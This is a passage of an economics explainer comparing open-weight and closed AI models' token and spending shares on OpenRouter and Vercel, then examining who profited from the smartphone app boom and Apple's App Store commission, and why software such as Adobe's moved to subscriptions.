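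The November figures group models by country. Chinese models processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total, but this is not the open-weight share, because some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. The national counts are also incomplete. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, attributed 86.7 trillion tokens to Chinese models and 19 trillion to American ones for a week in October, out of a total of 172 trillion. The remaining 66 trillion belonged to neither group.

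OpenRouter ranks models by tokens, and ranking them by spending gives a different order. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026) estimated in April that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was first by spending, at $25 million a month across 24 applications, but about fourth by tokens. Anthropic's share of tokens had fallen from about 25% to 12% in a year.

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, publishes both token and spending shares for its AI Gateway, a service much like OpenRouter. Its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reported that open-weight models accounted for 29% of the gateway's tokens in June 2026, up from 11% in April, but just under 4% of its spending. Vercel's shares imply that a closed-model token cost about ten times as much as an open-weight one in June and about six times as much in July.

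The table applies those two ratios to the cases where only the token share is known. The 62% for a single day in August comes from Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

| Data | Open share of tokens | Closed price ÷ open price | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 | 21% | 6 | 4% |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | 10 | Just under 4% |
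| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 6 | 8.6% |
| OpenRouter, early June 2026 | 69% | 6 to 10 (assumed) | 18% to 27% (calculated) |
| Vercel, 22 August 2026 | 62% | 6 to 10 (assumed) | 14% to 21% (calculated) |

The calculated shares are rough because they depend heavily on which models customers choose. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* gives list prices of $0.28 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8, about 89 times as much. If those were the only two models on OpenRouter and DeepSeek had 69% of tokens, it would receive about 2.5% of spending. OpenRouter's staff say Chinese open models usually cost 60% to 90% less than the American flagships. At 60% less, the same token share would account for 47% of spending.

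Even the measured shares have flaws. Vercel values every request at the developer's list price, ignoring discounts. Its monthly figures for open-weight models count only four Chinese companies that serve their own models, so they leave out Llama, Qwen and others. The August figure may use a wider definition. A token also doesn't represent a fixed amount of work. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as an earlier Kimi model, partly because customers gave it longer tasks.

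Google lost the most share on Vercel's gateway. Its share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. Much of the shift was in personal assistants and other consumer products. The four largest American labs' share of spending fell from 95% in June to 89% in July, and Google accounted for most of that drop. But almost none of the spending Google lost went to DeepSeek, which is too cheap to collect much revenue even at high volume. The growth in open models' revenue came from Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost over eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models.

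Anthropic, meanwhile, received 65% of the spending on OpenRouter with 30% of the tokens. Its total revenue was growing much faster than OpenRouter's figures suggest. Peterson reports that Anthropic's annualized sales rose from just over $5 billion in August 2025 to above $47 billion in May 2026, as open models came to dominate OpenRouter. No one knows how much faster Anthropic would have grown without those models.

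Both services attract unusual customers. OpenRouter's users are disproportionately independent developers and cost-conscious start-ups, and people who sign up for either service have chosen a product that makes it easy to change models. Neither service's data includes ChatGPT subscriptions or most of the large contracts that companies sign directly with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI received about 56% of spending on models in a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of technology chiefs at large companies, but 16% on Vercel's gateway in June. The investment firm a16z has stakes in OpenAI and OpenRouter, but a difference that large is more likely to reflect the customers than the firm's interests.

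### Companies that pay no model developer

A business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented computers pays only the cloud company, so its usage does not pass through OpenRouter or Vercel. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's Select Committee on China described several examples in a report published on 20 November. The committees, both chaired by Republicans, had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese models, and had obtained documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

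Airbnb and DoorDash both use Chinese AI models, but neither has paid a Chinese developer anything. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

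The revenue that closed-model companies miss in such cases may be small. Suppose each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries used 5,000 tokens, and a closed model cost $2 per million tokens. The bill would be $3,300 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Even ten times that would be less than 0.03% of the annual sales of a company that sells $47 billion a year. Thousands of such customers would add up, but the report cannot show how many there are. The committees chose its three companies because they used Chinese models, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the report calls them "illustrative, not exhaustive".

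The committees argue that the low prices will not last. They say that leading Chinese developers rely on state funds and subsidised computing to sustain heavy losses, and that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Subsidies may well help to pay for training, but they do not explain why independent American hosts, which have to cover their own computing costs, can also offer these models cheaply. A stricter licence would apply only to later models, just as Redis's applied only to later versions of its software.

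Open models may not keep catching up as quickly. According to the report, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If American companies learn to prevent this, their lead could grow. The committees have reason to stress this explanation because they want to restrict Chinese models, and the report does not establish how much of the progress came from copying.

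### Why customers still pay for closed models

For difficult work, the most convincing explanation is that closed models are better in ways that benchmarks don't measure. In coding, the largest use on Vercel's gateway, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July 2026, but Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending.

A small difference in reliability can justify a large difference in price. Suppose a coding task costs $6 with a closed model and $1 with an open one, but the open model fails on one more task in every ten. If each failure uses $60 of a programmer's time, the extra failures cost an average of $6 per task, more than the $5 saved. The open model is the better buy for translating a product description, where a mistake costs little. This fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that in late 2025 OpenRouter's customers used much more capable models for programming than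 for translation or trivia.

Open models' share of Vercel's spending more than doubled in a single month once two better ones, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, were available, even though these cost far more than earlier open models. This suggests that customers had not been avoiding open models simply because they were open. NeuronFeed's *Open weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*, which summarises a report by Mozilla, a supporter of open-source software, reports that Kimi K3 scored 57 and Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on a widely used index of benchmarks, the narrowest gap so far.

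Switching costs explain less on these two services, where changing models can take one line of code. Three quarters of Vercel's larger customers changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in July. Switching can be much harder elsewhere, because a company adapts its instructions, tests and software to how a particular model behaves. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. Switching costs can therefore protect an open model too, once a company has adopted it.

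Some customers don't keep up with new models, which could explain part of GPT-4.1's popularity in 2025. But it is a poor explanation for the choices of Vercel's customers a year later, because 81% of the tokens they used in July 2026 went to models that weren't on the gateway six months earlier.

Large organisations also pay for a supplier they can hold responsible. Nagle and Yue compare this to the saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM, and this accountability was part of what Red Hat sold with free Linux. In June 2026, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model, but such models accounted for 29% of tokens, so much of that volume came from a minority of heavy users. In a later three-month period, nine of the ten models used by the most teams came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, according to Vercel's *AI model leaderboards* (2026).

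Security worries about Chinese models are partly a misunderstanding. Nagle and Yue met organisations that believed a Chinese model would send their data to China even if it ran on their own machines. The House committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces that risk. They are more concerned that a model could behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees recommend, among other measures, barring Chinese models from federal contract work and building an American open-weight alternative. A ban alone would push some government suppliers back to closed models, but a good American alternative would let them keep paying the lower price.

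## Who made money when every business built an app?

Apple and Google profited most dependably from the app boom, because almost every smartphone app runs on one of their two operating systems. A few new companies, such as Uber and Instagram, also became very valuable. Most existing businesses gained no lasting advantage from having an app, since their rivals soon had one too.

Anyone can build on Linux without permission, but an iPhone app reached customers only if Apple approved it, and Apple took 30% of many in-app payments.

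### An app for everything

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 with about 500 apps, and Google opened a similar store for Android phones that October. Apple's slogan in 2009 was "There's an app for that", and by the end of 2013 its store offered more than a million apps. Apps are complements to phones, so every useful app that an outside developer wrote made an iPhone worth more.

Existing businesses had practical reasons to build apps. Apps let bank customers check a balance without visiting a branch and let restaurants take orders without answering the phone. Makers of household devices added apps to light bulbs, door locks and bathroom scales, sometimes with little purpose. Juicero raised about $120 million to sell an internet-connected juice press, which cost $699 at launch. In April 2017 Bloomberg reporters found that they could squeeze the company's packets of chopped fruit by hand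 about as fast as the press could, and Juicero closed that September.

The venture firm Kleiner Perkins set up a $100 million fund for iPhone apps in March 2008, four months before the App Store opened. Color, a photo-sharing app, raised $41 million before its release in 2011, but few people used it, and it closed at the end of 2012.

### Why rivals' apps cancelled out

Suppose two pizza shops each earn $100,000 a year in profit, and an app costs $20,000 a year to build and run. If only one shop has an app, that shop takes $30,000 of profit from the other. If both have one, they split the customers as before.

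| | Shop A's profit | Shop B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has an app | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Only A has an app | $110,000 | $70,000 |
| Both have apps | $80,000 | $80,000 |

Shop A gains $10,000 by going first. Shop B then builds an app too, because it would make $80,000 with one and only $70,000 without. Both shops end up $20,000 worse off than before, but either would lose another $10,000 if it alone dropped its app. The $40,000 they spend goes to programmers, cloud companies and other suppliers, and customers get an easier way to order.

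An app that cuts costs can have a similar result. JPMorgan told investors in 2014 that a deposit cost it 65 cents if a customer went to a teller and 3 cents if the customer photographed the cheque with a phone. If only one bank had this saving, it could keep the money or use it to undercut its rivals. But USAA had offered phone deposits since 2009, JPMorgan since 2010, and other large American banks followed. Once they all had the saving, any bank that offered lower fees or better interest put pressure on the others to match it. Banks probably kept part of the money, since people rarely change banks, but none of them gained much advantage over the others.

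Businesses did better when an app strengthened something that rivals could not buy. Domino's spread the cost of one ordering system over more than 5,000 American outlets, and by 2018 about 65% of its US sales were digital. It had also changed its pizza recipe, so the app does not explain all its success. Starbucks customers load money into its app before they spend it, in effect lending the company more than $1 billion without interest. Independent pizzerias lack that scale and following, and many now get orders through DoorDash, which in 2021 offered restaurants plans with commissions of 15% to 30%.

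Customer data may be another advantage that is hard to copy. Wu (2023), in *Mobile App, Firm Risk, and Growth*, valued the apps of publicly traded companies and found that companies with more valuable apps had less firm-specific risk, meaning risk that doesn't come from the market as a whole. The link was stronger for apps that collected data about their users. This does not prove that the apps reduced the risk, because well-run companies may build better apps.

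### Uber and its copies

Uber relied on smartphones to locate riders and drivers and match them within seconds. Its customers benefited long before the company reported a profit. Peter Cohen, Robert Hahn and colleagues, some of whom worked for Uber, estimated that benefit in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus* (2016). Uber raised fares at busy times but rounded the increase, so riders in almost identical conditions could see different prices. The researchers compared how many riders accepted each price to estimate how much riders valued a trip. For every dollar spent on UberX, the company's standard service, riders got about $1.60 of benefit beyond what they paid, a total of $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015.

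Investors paid for some of that benefit, because Uber was selling many rides at a loss. Its operating losses totaled more than $30 billion before its first annual operating profit in 2023. In 2024 it made an operating profit of $2.8 billion on revenue of $44 billion.

Other founders promised an "Uber for" almost every household chore. The amounts in the table are approximate.

| Company | Service | Raised from investors | Outcome |
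|---|---|---|---|
| Homejoy | Cleaning | $40 million | Closed, 2015 |
| Washio | Laundry | $17 million | Closed, 2016 |
| Luxe | Parking | $75 million | Volvo bought its technology, 2017 |
| Shyp | Posting parcels | $62 million | Closed, 2018 |
| Munchery | Cooked meals | $125 million | Closed, 2019 |

Other companies could copy Uber's app more easily than its repeat business. Uber's riders often needed another ride within days and rarely cared which driver came, so a large pool of drivers kept them coming back. Customers of Homejoy, a house-cleaning service, could hire a cleaner they liked directly and stop paying Homejoy. Homejoy sold first visits for as little as $19, and many customers never paid full price. It also faced lawsuits from cleaners who said they were employees. Much of the money invested in such companies went to customers as discounts, to workers as pay, and to Google and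 Facebook for advertisements.

A few copies did survive. DoorDash made its first full-year profit in 2024, 11 years after its founding.

Instagram and WhatsApp needed far less money. Instagram had 13 employees and no revenue when Facebook agreed to buy it for $1 billion in April 2012. WhatsApp had revenue of $10.2 million in 2013 and lost $138 million. Facebook agreed to buy it for $19 billion in February 2014, and the price rose to about $22 billion by completion because Facebook was paying partly in shares, which had gone up.

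The founders and early investors of Instagram and WhatsApp made fortunes, but the later profits went to Facebook. Court papers show that Instagram brought in $32.4 billion in revenue in 2021. Facebook already had advertisers, a sales force and a system for choosing which ad to show each person, and Instagram would have had to acquire all three on its own. WhatsApp's users kept most of its value, because it replaced text messages that phone companies had often charged for.

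### How Apple and Google collected

A commission on sales can take most of a developer's profit. Suppose a company sells $10 of virtual coins in a game and spends $6 on staff, servers and advertising. It would make $4 without a commission, but Apple's 30% takes $3 of that. In general, the commission takes a share *c* ÷ *m* of the profit, where *c* is the commission rate and *m* is the developer's profit margin before paying it. Here that is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. The developer can raise its price, but some customers will then stop buying.

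Apple could enforce the 30% commission because it required developers to sell digital goods through its own payment system, which deducted the commission before passing on the rest. From 2021 it charged 15% to developers with sales of up to $1 million a year. Sales of physical goods and services were exempt, so Apple took up to $6 from a $20 purchase of game coins but nothing from a $20 pizza order.

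Apple also earned money from placement. Since 2016 developers have been able to buy advertisements at the top of App Store search results, and some buy them on searches for their own names so that a rival does not appear first. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that Apple's own apps came first in more than 700 searches. Google paid Apple much more, $20 billion in 2022, mainly so that Apple's browser would use Google for web searches. Google also earns money from search on Android.

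Apple took more than $15 billion from the App Store in 2020, according to TweakTown's *Apple's 30% App Store commission is 'supracompetitive,' court declares*, compared with about $138 billion from iPhone sales in that financial year. Outside developers helped Apple even when they paid it nothing, because people bought iPhones partly to use their apps. Platform Papers' *The Complementor's Dilemma* gives WhatsApp and Spotify as examples and warns that a platform owner may start to treat a successful app as a threat.

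Phone buyers may benefit from some of the commission. According to the theory in Toulouse School of Economics' *Is Big Tech rivalry hurting app developers?*, a company that expects commission from each new user can afford to sell its phones for less. But competition for phone buyers doesn't necessarily lower commissions. Each platform also gains if its rival earns less from apps, and under some conditions this pushes commissions above the level best for everyone together, including developers.

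### What the courts found about Apple's commission

A lawsuit by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, made public much of Apple's internal evidence. In August 2020 Epic let iPhone players pay it directly, which broke Apple's rules. Apple removed the game, and Epic sued. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Epic challenged Apple's ban on other sources of iPhone apps, its compulsory payment system, and its rules against telling customers about other ways to pay.

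An expert for Epic estimated that Apple's App Store had an operating margin of more than 75% in both 2018 and 2019. Apple objected that the estimate ignored costs the store shared with the rest of the company, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers concluded in September 2021 that the margin was extraordinarily high on any measure. According to TweakTown, she also found that Apple had based its 30% commission on what other platforms, such as games consoles, charged, and had not properly justified it.

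Apple won on nine of the ten claims in Epic's lawsuit, though TweakTown calls the ruling a big win for developers. Apple had more than 55% of the market for mobile game transactions, but the judge decided that this share and its high profits did not prove it was an illegal monopolist. Epic had to pay Apple 30% of the roughly $12 million it had collected directly.

Epic's one victory was an order that Apple let developers tell customers about other ways to pay. In January 2024 Apple began to allow links to outside websites, but it charged 27% on purchases made within seven days of a customer following a link, according to Pixel Envy's *U.S. Judge Rules Apple Is Not in Compliance With Injunction*. A developer that paid 27% to Apple and about 3% to a card processor saved nothing. By May 2024 only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links. In April 2025 the judge found that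 Apple had wilfully violated the order, banned any charge on linked purchases and asked prosecutors to consider a criminal case.

An appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but held that Apple could charge some fee. On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear Apple's appeal (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). Apple (2026) argues that a court should punish only conduct that its order clearly forbade. Epic replies that Apple defied the spirit of the order (AppleInsider, 2026, *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit*). The Supreme Court will hear arguments on 11 January 2027. *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Spotify and Microsoft, which both sell digital products to iPhone users, also support Epic.

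American developers pay no fee on linked purchases until the dispute ends, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026). In August 2026 Apple proposed a 15% commission to the lower court, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. European rules changed the same month. Lovejoy's *Apple's long-running app store battle with the EU* (2026) reports that Apple now charges developers there 5% to 26%, depending on their turnover and how they sell, and that the EU has welcomed the new terms.

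| Digital purchase of $10 | Apple's rate | Apple takes |
|---|---|---|
| US, inside the app, standard rate | 30% | $3.00 |
| US, inside the app, small developer | 15% | $1.50 |
| US, through a link, January 2024 to April 2025 | 27% | $2.70 |
| US, through a link, November 2026 | 0% | $0 |
| US, Apple's proposal of August 2026 | 15% | $1.50 |
| EU, from August 2026 | 5% to 26% | $0.50 to $2.60 |

Other courts have been tougher on the platforms. Epic won its case against Google before a jury, and an appeals court upheld the resulting order in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025). In October 2026 Australia's top court ordered Apple to allow rival app shops on iPhones, according to TechRadar's *Apple just got slapped for 'non-competitive conduct' by Australia's top court*. A platform owner's share therefore depends partly on what judges and regulators will allow, and they took more than a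 decade to force large changes.

### A few apps took most of the money

Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app sales, reported that users spent about $22 billion in Apple's and Google's app stores in the third quarter of 2019. The top 1% of publishers with any revenue, 1,526 companies, received $20.5 billion, or 93%, an average of about $13.4 million each before commission. The other 151,056 shared $1.5 billion, or about $10,000 each before commission. Sensor Tower also estimated that about 98% of the companies paying Apple a commission were small enough to qualify for its 15% rate, but that they brought in less than 5% of App Store revenue in 2019. Apple could therefore halve the rate for nearly all of its developers without losing much revenue.

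Customer spending was just as uneven. Games brought in about 70% of App Store revenue, according to the evidence in Epic's case. In the third quarter of 2017, fewer than one in 200 Apple accounts generated 53.7% of the store's sales, while 81% of accounts spent nothing. The top 1% of iPhone gamers spend about $2,700 a year each, according to Game Industry Library. A developer without many such customers had to earn money another way, usually from advertising.

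Timothy Bresnahan, who helped define general-purpose technologies, examined the app industry's early years with Jason Davis and Pai-Ling Yin in *Economic Value Creation in Mobile Applications* (2015). Nobody knew in advance which uses of a phone people would value, so developers had to try many of them. Apple and Google made this cheap by supplying programming tools, a shop and a way to collect payment. The main difficulty was then getting people to notice an app among hundreds of thousands of others, rather than writing it. Users could miss a good app, leaving its value unrealised.

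A later paper by Bresnahan, Yin and Xing Li describes one way developers dealt with this. The app stores published lists of the most downloaded apps, and a place on a list brought more downloads. New developers therefore paid people to download their apps, often through advertisements in apps that were already popular. Users' attention had become scarce, and the developers of established apps could sell it to newcomers.

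### When Apple or Google enters a developer's market

The owner of a platform can also release its own version of a successful app. Developers call this "Sherlocking", after Apple copied the features of a search program called Watson into its own product, Sherlock.

*Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses* (Wen and Zhu, 2019) studies how Android developers react to the threat of competition from Google, using the fact that Google often followed Apple into a market. It counts 31 occasions between 2007 and 2015 when Apple released an app or feature that competed with outside iPhone developers. Google entered the same market in 84% of these cases, usually after Apple. When Apple released a torch for the iPhone, the makers of Android torch apps therefore had reason to expect one from Google.

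Wen and Zhu studied three such markets: torches, podcasts and Guided Access, a feature that locks a phone to a single app. They compared how Android apps in these markets changed after Apple's entry with how other apps in the same categories changed. Developers under threat reduced innovation on the affected apps by 5.1%, as measured by updates, and raised prices by 1.8%. They updated their other apps 4% more often and released 3% to 10% more new ones. Developers of popular apps instead increased innovation by 7.8% on the threatened apps and by 15% on their others. Wen and Zhu suggest that these developers were preparing to compete with Google or to sell their companies to it.

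The price result is less certain than the shift in effort. In *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (2016), an earlier version of the study, Wen and Zhu reported that prices rose only after Google entered. Users also don't necessarily lose when developers work less on a threatened app, since many torch apps did much the same thing.

*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) covers far more cases. It studies 22 markets that Apple entered between September 2016 and April 2021. In ten, Apple released a separate app, such as Translate, and in the other twelve it built a feature into the iPhone's software. Leyden used a language model to find the apps whose descriptions were closest to Apple's product, then used similar apps in Google's app store to estimate what would have happened if Apple had not entered. About 22% fewer new competitors appeared after Apple entered, but existing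 apps were no more likely to leave.

Some existing developers began charging for apps that had been free, even though Apple's version cost nothing. A free app with advertisements has little advantage over a free Apple product, so it makes sense for developers to focus on customers who will pay for something different. This happened almost entirely where Apple had built in a feature, and the share of free apps there fell by 7.6 percentage points. Many markets showed no effect.

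Wen and Zhu found that Android developers also change their behaviour when Apple enters a market, so Leyden's comparison with apps in Google's shop can't show exactly what would have happened without Apple's entry. If Android developers raised their prices too, the comparison would understate Apple's effect on prices.

Other studies disagree about whether such entry harms developers. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer and colleagues, 2018) followed 6,620 apps around the launch of Google Photos in 2015 and estimated that the launch made rival photography apps 9.6% more likely to receive a major update. The launch seems to have drawn attention to photography apps in general. *App Store Marketplace Competition* (2023) found that new apps from Apple helped outside developers, while new apps from Google cost them users. *Competing with the platform* (Kapacinskaite and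 Mostajabi, 2024) found that after Apple released its Files app in 2017, developers who sold only through Apple worked harder on their competing apps, while those who also sold through Google, and so had another way to reach customers, shifted effort to Google's platform.

### Sales that earned Apple nothing

Apple took no commission on most of the money that people spent through iPhone apps. A study that Apple commissioned put sales through apps at $1.3 trillion in 2024. Physical goods and services, such as groceries and taxi rides, accounted for just over $1 trillion, advertising for $150 billion and digital goods for $131 billion. Apple said that more than 90% of the total carried no commission. Apple had an interest in a large total, and this one includes the full price of supermarket orders that customers might otherwise have placed on a laptop or paid for at a till. But Apple does exempt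 physical goods and services from commission, which let Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb grow into large companies without giving it a share of each sale.

They still had to pay Google for other things it controlled. Uber's 2019 IPO prospectus shows that it paid Google $58 million for maps and $631 million for advertising and marketing over the previous three years.

Developers of digital goods could prosper despite the commission. Supercell, the Finnish company behind the game *Clash of Clans*, reported 2014 earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of about $565 million on revenue of $1.7 billion. Well-known companies could also avoid the commission. Netflix stopped accepting new subscriptions through its iPhone app in 2018 and sent customers to its website instead. A start-up that depended on the App Store for customers could hardly do the same.

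Facebook and Instagram paid no commission on most of their advertising, but they depended on Apple's rules. In April 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refused, which made advertisements harder to target. Facebook's owner, Meta, estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022. Its operating profit that year was still $28.9 billion.

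## Did hosting costs turn software from a purchase into a subscription?

Hosting costs are only part of the reason software became a subscription. They help explain why Dropbox, Salesforce and many phone apps charge by the month. They do not explain why Adobe and Microsoft moved to subscriptions, since Photoshop and Word still ran mainly on customers' own computers. Adobe's bigger problem was that people who owned a copy of Photoshop could keep using it for years without paying again.

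### How a single payment runs out

Software companies used to sell mostly perpetual licences, which let a customer pay once and use one version of a program indefinitely. This worked because a program on the customer's computer cost the seller almost nothing after the sale. But a program that keeps the customer's files on the seller's servers costs the seller money every month.

Suppose a company sells a photo-storage program for $60, and hosting each customer's photos costs $1.50 a month. Hosting uses up the whole price in 40 months, even if the company spends nothing on programmers or advertising.

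New sales can hide the problem for a while. If the company sells 1,000 licences a month and nobody leaves, it takes in $60,000 a month, but its monthly hosting bill grows by $1,500 each month. The bill reaches $60,000 in month 40. After that the company loses money every month, and by month 79 it has spent everything it took in.

A single payment can still sometimes sustain a hosted product. The company could charge $180 and invest the money at 10% a year, which would cover the $18 annual bill forever. Hosting also tends to get cheaper. If the cost fell by 30% a year, each customer would cost $18 in the first year, $12.60 in the second and never more than $60 in total. Players of the online game *Guild Wars*, released in 2005, paid no monthly fee to use the developer's servers, which were still running 20 years later, though the developer kept selling them expansions.

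With a subscription, the seller doesn't have to guess how long customers will stay, how much they will store or how fast costs will fall.

### Products with servers and products without

Salesforce, founded in 1999, ran its program for managing sales contacts on its own servers from the start and charged a monthly fee per user. Customers had nothing to install, so this case fits the hosting explanation well.

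Microsoft fits the hosting-cost explanation less well. It began selling Office by subscription to businesses in 2011 and to households in 2013, at $100 a year, but it never stopped selling Word and Excel for a single payment. The 2024 home version cost $150 for one computer. It did not include the online storage that subscribers get, which Microsoft needs servers to provide.

A seller can also leave hosting to the customer. In January 2024 the software company 37signals began selling Campfire, a chat program, for a single payment of $299, and customers ran it on their own servers. 37signals made the program free the following year, which suggests that it had not been very profitable.

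Adobe announced in November 2011 that it would move its design programs to subscription. Customers had been paying hundreds of dollars for a version that Adobe replaced every 18 to 20 months, according to CFO magazine. The subscription service, Creative Cloud, opened in May 2012. A year later Adobe said that Creative Suite 6, also released in May 2012, would be the last suite it sold with a perpetual licence. Subscribers got online storage and other services, but they still downloaded Photoshop and ran it on their own machines.

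Some customers saw the gap in the argument at once. Matt (2013), an Adobe customer, started a protest thread on the company's forum, and it drew almost 1,900 replies. Adobe's Mike Chambers wrote in the thread that more and more features of the desktop programs would depend on online services. Another participant replied that this was no reason to make the software "rental only" and take it away from people who stopped paying.

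Hosting costs matter more for cheap phone apps. A developer that sold an app for $4.99 kept about $3.49 after Apple's commission. If it then added a service that copied data between a customer's devices, at a cost of 10 cents per customer per month, the $3.49 would cover about 35 months of the service.

Apple's rules also pushed developers toward subscriptions. The App Store gave them no simple way to offer existing customers a discount on a new version. Until 2016, Apple allowed subscriptions only in a few categories, such as news and video. That year it opened them to every kind of app and cut its commission from 30% to 15% after a subscriber's first year. On a $5 monthly subscription, a developer kept $42 in the first year and $51 in each later year.

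Two writing apps switched to subscriptions in the summer of 2017. Day One, a diary app, ran its own servers to synchronise entries. Ulysses, an app for longer texts, relied on Apple's iCloud, so it had no sync servers to pay for. The Ulysses developers said they needed regular income to keep improving the app. Programmers' wages are a monthly cost whether or not a product uses a server.

### What happened to Adobe's revenue

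Adobe's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for the year to November 2013, gives several reasons for the move to subscriptions. Adobe expected low monthly prices to attract new users and people with old versions who had refused to pay for upgrades. It also wanted everyone to use the latest version, and it wanted recurring revenue that was easier to predict.

The first two years were painful. The 2014 to 2017 figures come from a later Adobe annual report, and the 2025 figures come from Adobe's most recent one.

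| Year to November | Revenue | Net income | Net income as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $4.2 billion | $0.83 billion | 20% |
| 2012 | $4.4 billion | $0.83 billion | 19% |
| 2013 | $4.1 billion | $0.29 billion | 7% |
| 2014 | $4.1 billion | $0.27 billion | 6% |
| 2015 | $4.8 billion | $0.63 billion | 13% |
| 2017 | $7.3 billion | $1.69 billion | 23% |
| 2025 | $23.8 billion | $7.13 billion | 30% |

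Much of the dip came from timing. If a customer bought a $1,200 licence in September, Adobe could count all $1,200 as revenue that year. A customer who began a $50 monthly subscription in September added only $150 by the end of Adobe's financial year in November, but went on paying the next year. Adobe's costs were not delayed in the same way, and its operating expenses rose by 11% in 2013 while revenue fell by 8%.

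Adobe had aimed for about 4 million subscriptions by the end of 2015 and reported 6.17 million. By then its creative subscriptions were worth $2.6 billion a year, compared with about $2 billion of revenue from all its creative products in 2012. Some of the later growth in the table came from Adobe's software for managing marketing campaigns, a separate business that it expanded partly by buying other companies.

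### Competing with your own past sales

In May 2013, Adobe told investors that 7.2 million of the 12.8 million copies of its creative programs and suites in use, or 56%, were older than the latest version (Adobe, 2013). That version had been out for less than a year when Adobe counted the copies in early 2013, so some customers with older copies would have upgraded later. Adobe was earning nothing from them in the meantime.

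The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that a company selling a durable product is tempted to cut its price once its keenest customers have bought, because the remaining customers will pay less. Customers expect this and wait. If they are patient enough and the seller can change its price at any moment, even a monopolist has to charge little more than its costs. Jeremy Bulow showed in 1982 how renting the product instead of selling it removes the temptation.

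Here is a version of Bulow's argument with round numbers. A program lasts two years and costs nothing to copy. There are 1,000 possible customers, and the value they place on a year's use is spread evenly between $0 and $100.

If the company rents the program out, its best price is $50 a year. Half of the customers pay it, in both years.

If the company sells the program, it will want to cut the price in the second year to reach people who did not buy in the first. Customers expect this, so they will not pay $100 in advance for two years' use. The company does best by charging $90 in the first year, which attracts 400 buyers, and $30 in the second, which attracts another 300. The 400th buyer values a year's use at $60, and so gains $30 either by paying $90 for two years or by waiting and paying $30 for one.

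| | Seller receives | Customers' benefit beyond the price |
|---|---|---|
| Renting at $50 a year | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Selling at $90, then $30 | $45,000 | $32,500 |

In this example, which has no hosting costs, renting earns the seller $5,000 more than selling and leaves customers $7,500 worse off. The $2,500 difference is a net loss. When the company rents, 200 people who would have bought the program at $30 never use it, which loses $8,000 of benefit, while another 100 start using it a year earlier, which adds $5,500.

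An old copy of a program also competes with each new version. Suppose a designer gets $300 a year of benefit from an old version of Photoshop and would get $340 from a new one. A designer who owns the old version would pay at most $40 a year for the new one, but a designer who can only rent Photoshop loses the full $340 by not paying. Competitors limit how much of that Adobe can charge, but few programs could replace Photoshop for professionals in 2013.

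Adobe's figures are consistent with this. In early 2013, it had 479,000 individual and team subscriptions worth $233 million a year, or about $490 each. In 2012, its creative products brought in about $2 billion from 12.8 million copies in use, or roughly $160 per copy. The difference is still large even though the comparison overstates the gain from subscriptions, because four fifths of these early subscribers took the full set of programs, while a third of the copies in use were single programs.

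Companies rented out durable products for this sort of reason long before anyone hosted software. IBM leased its office machines, and United Shoe Machinery leased equipment to shoe factories. American antitrust cases in the 1950s required both to offer machines for sale as well. Many leases also covered repairs, so the durable-goods problem was probably not the only motive.

### Steadier revenue, piracy and the other explanations

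Before subscriptions, Adobe's income came in bursts with each new release. *Adobe Creative Suite going subscription-only* (2013) relays a report that the company had long wanted steadier revenue, and that the difficulty of getting customers to upgrade was affecting its product decisions. A recession made this worse, since customers could easily put off an upgrade. Adobe's revenue fell from $3.6 billion in 2008 to $2.9 billion in 2009. By the time of McKinsey's *Reborn in the cloud*, an interview with two Adobe executives, recurring revenue had risen from 19% of the total in 2011 to 70%.

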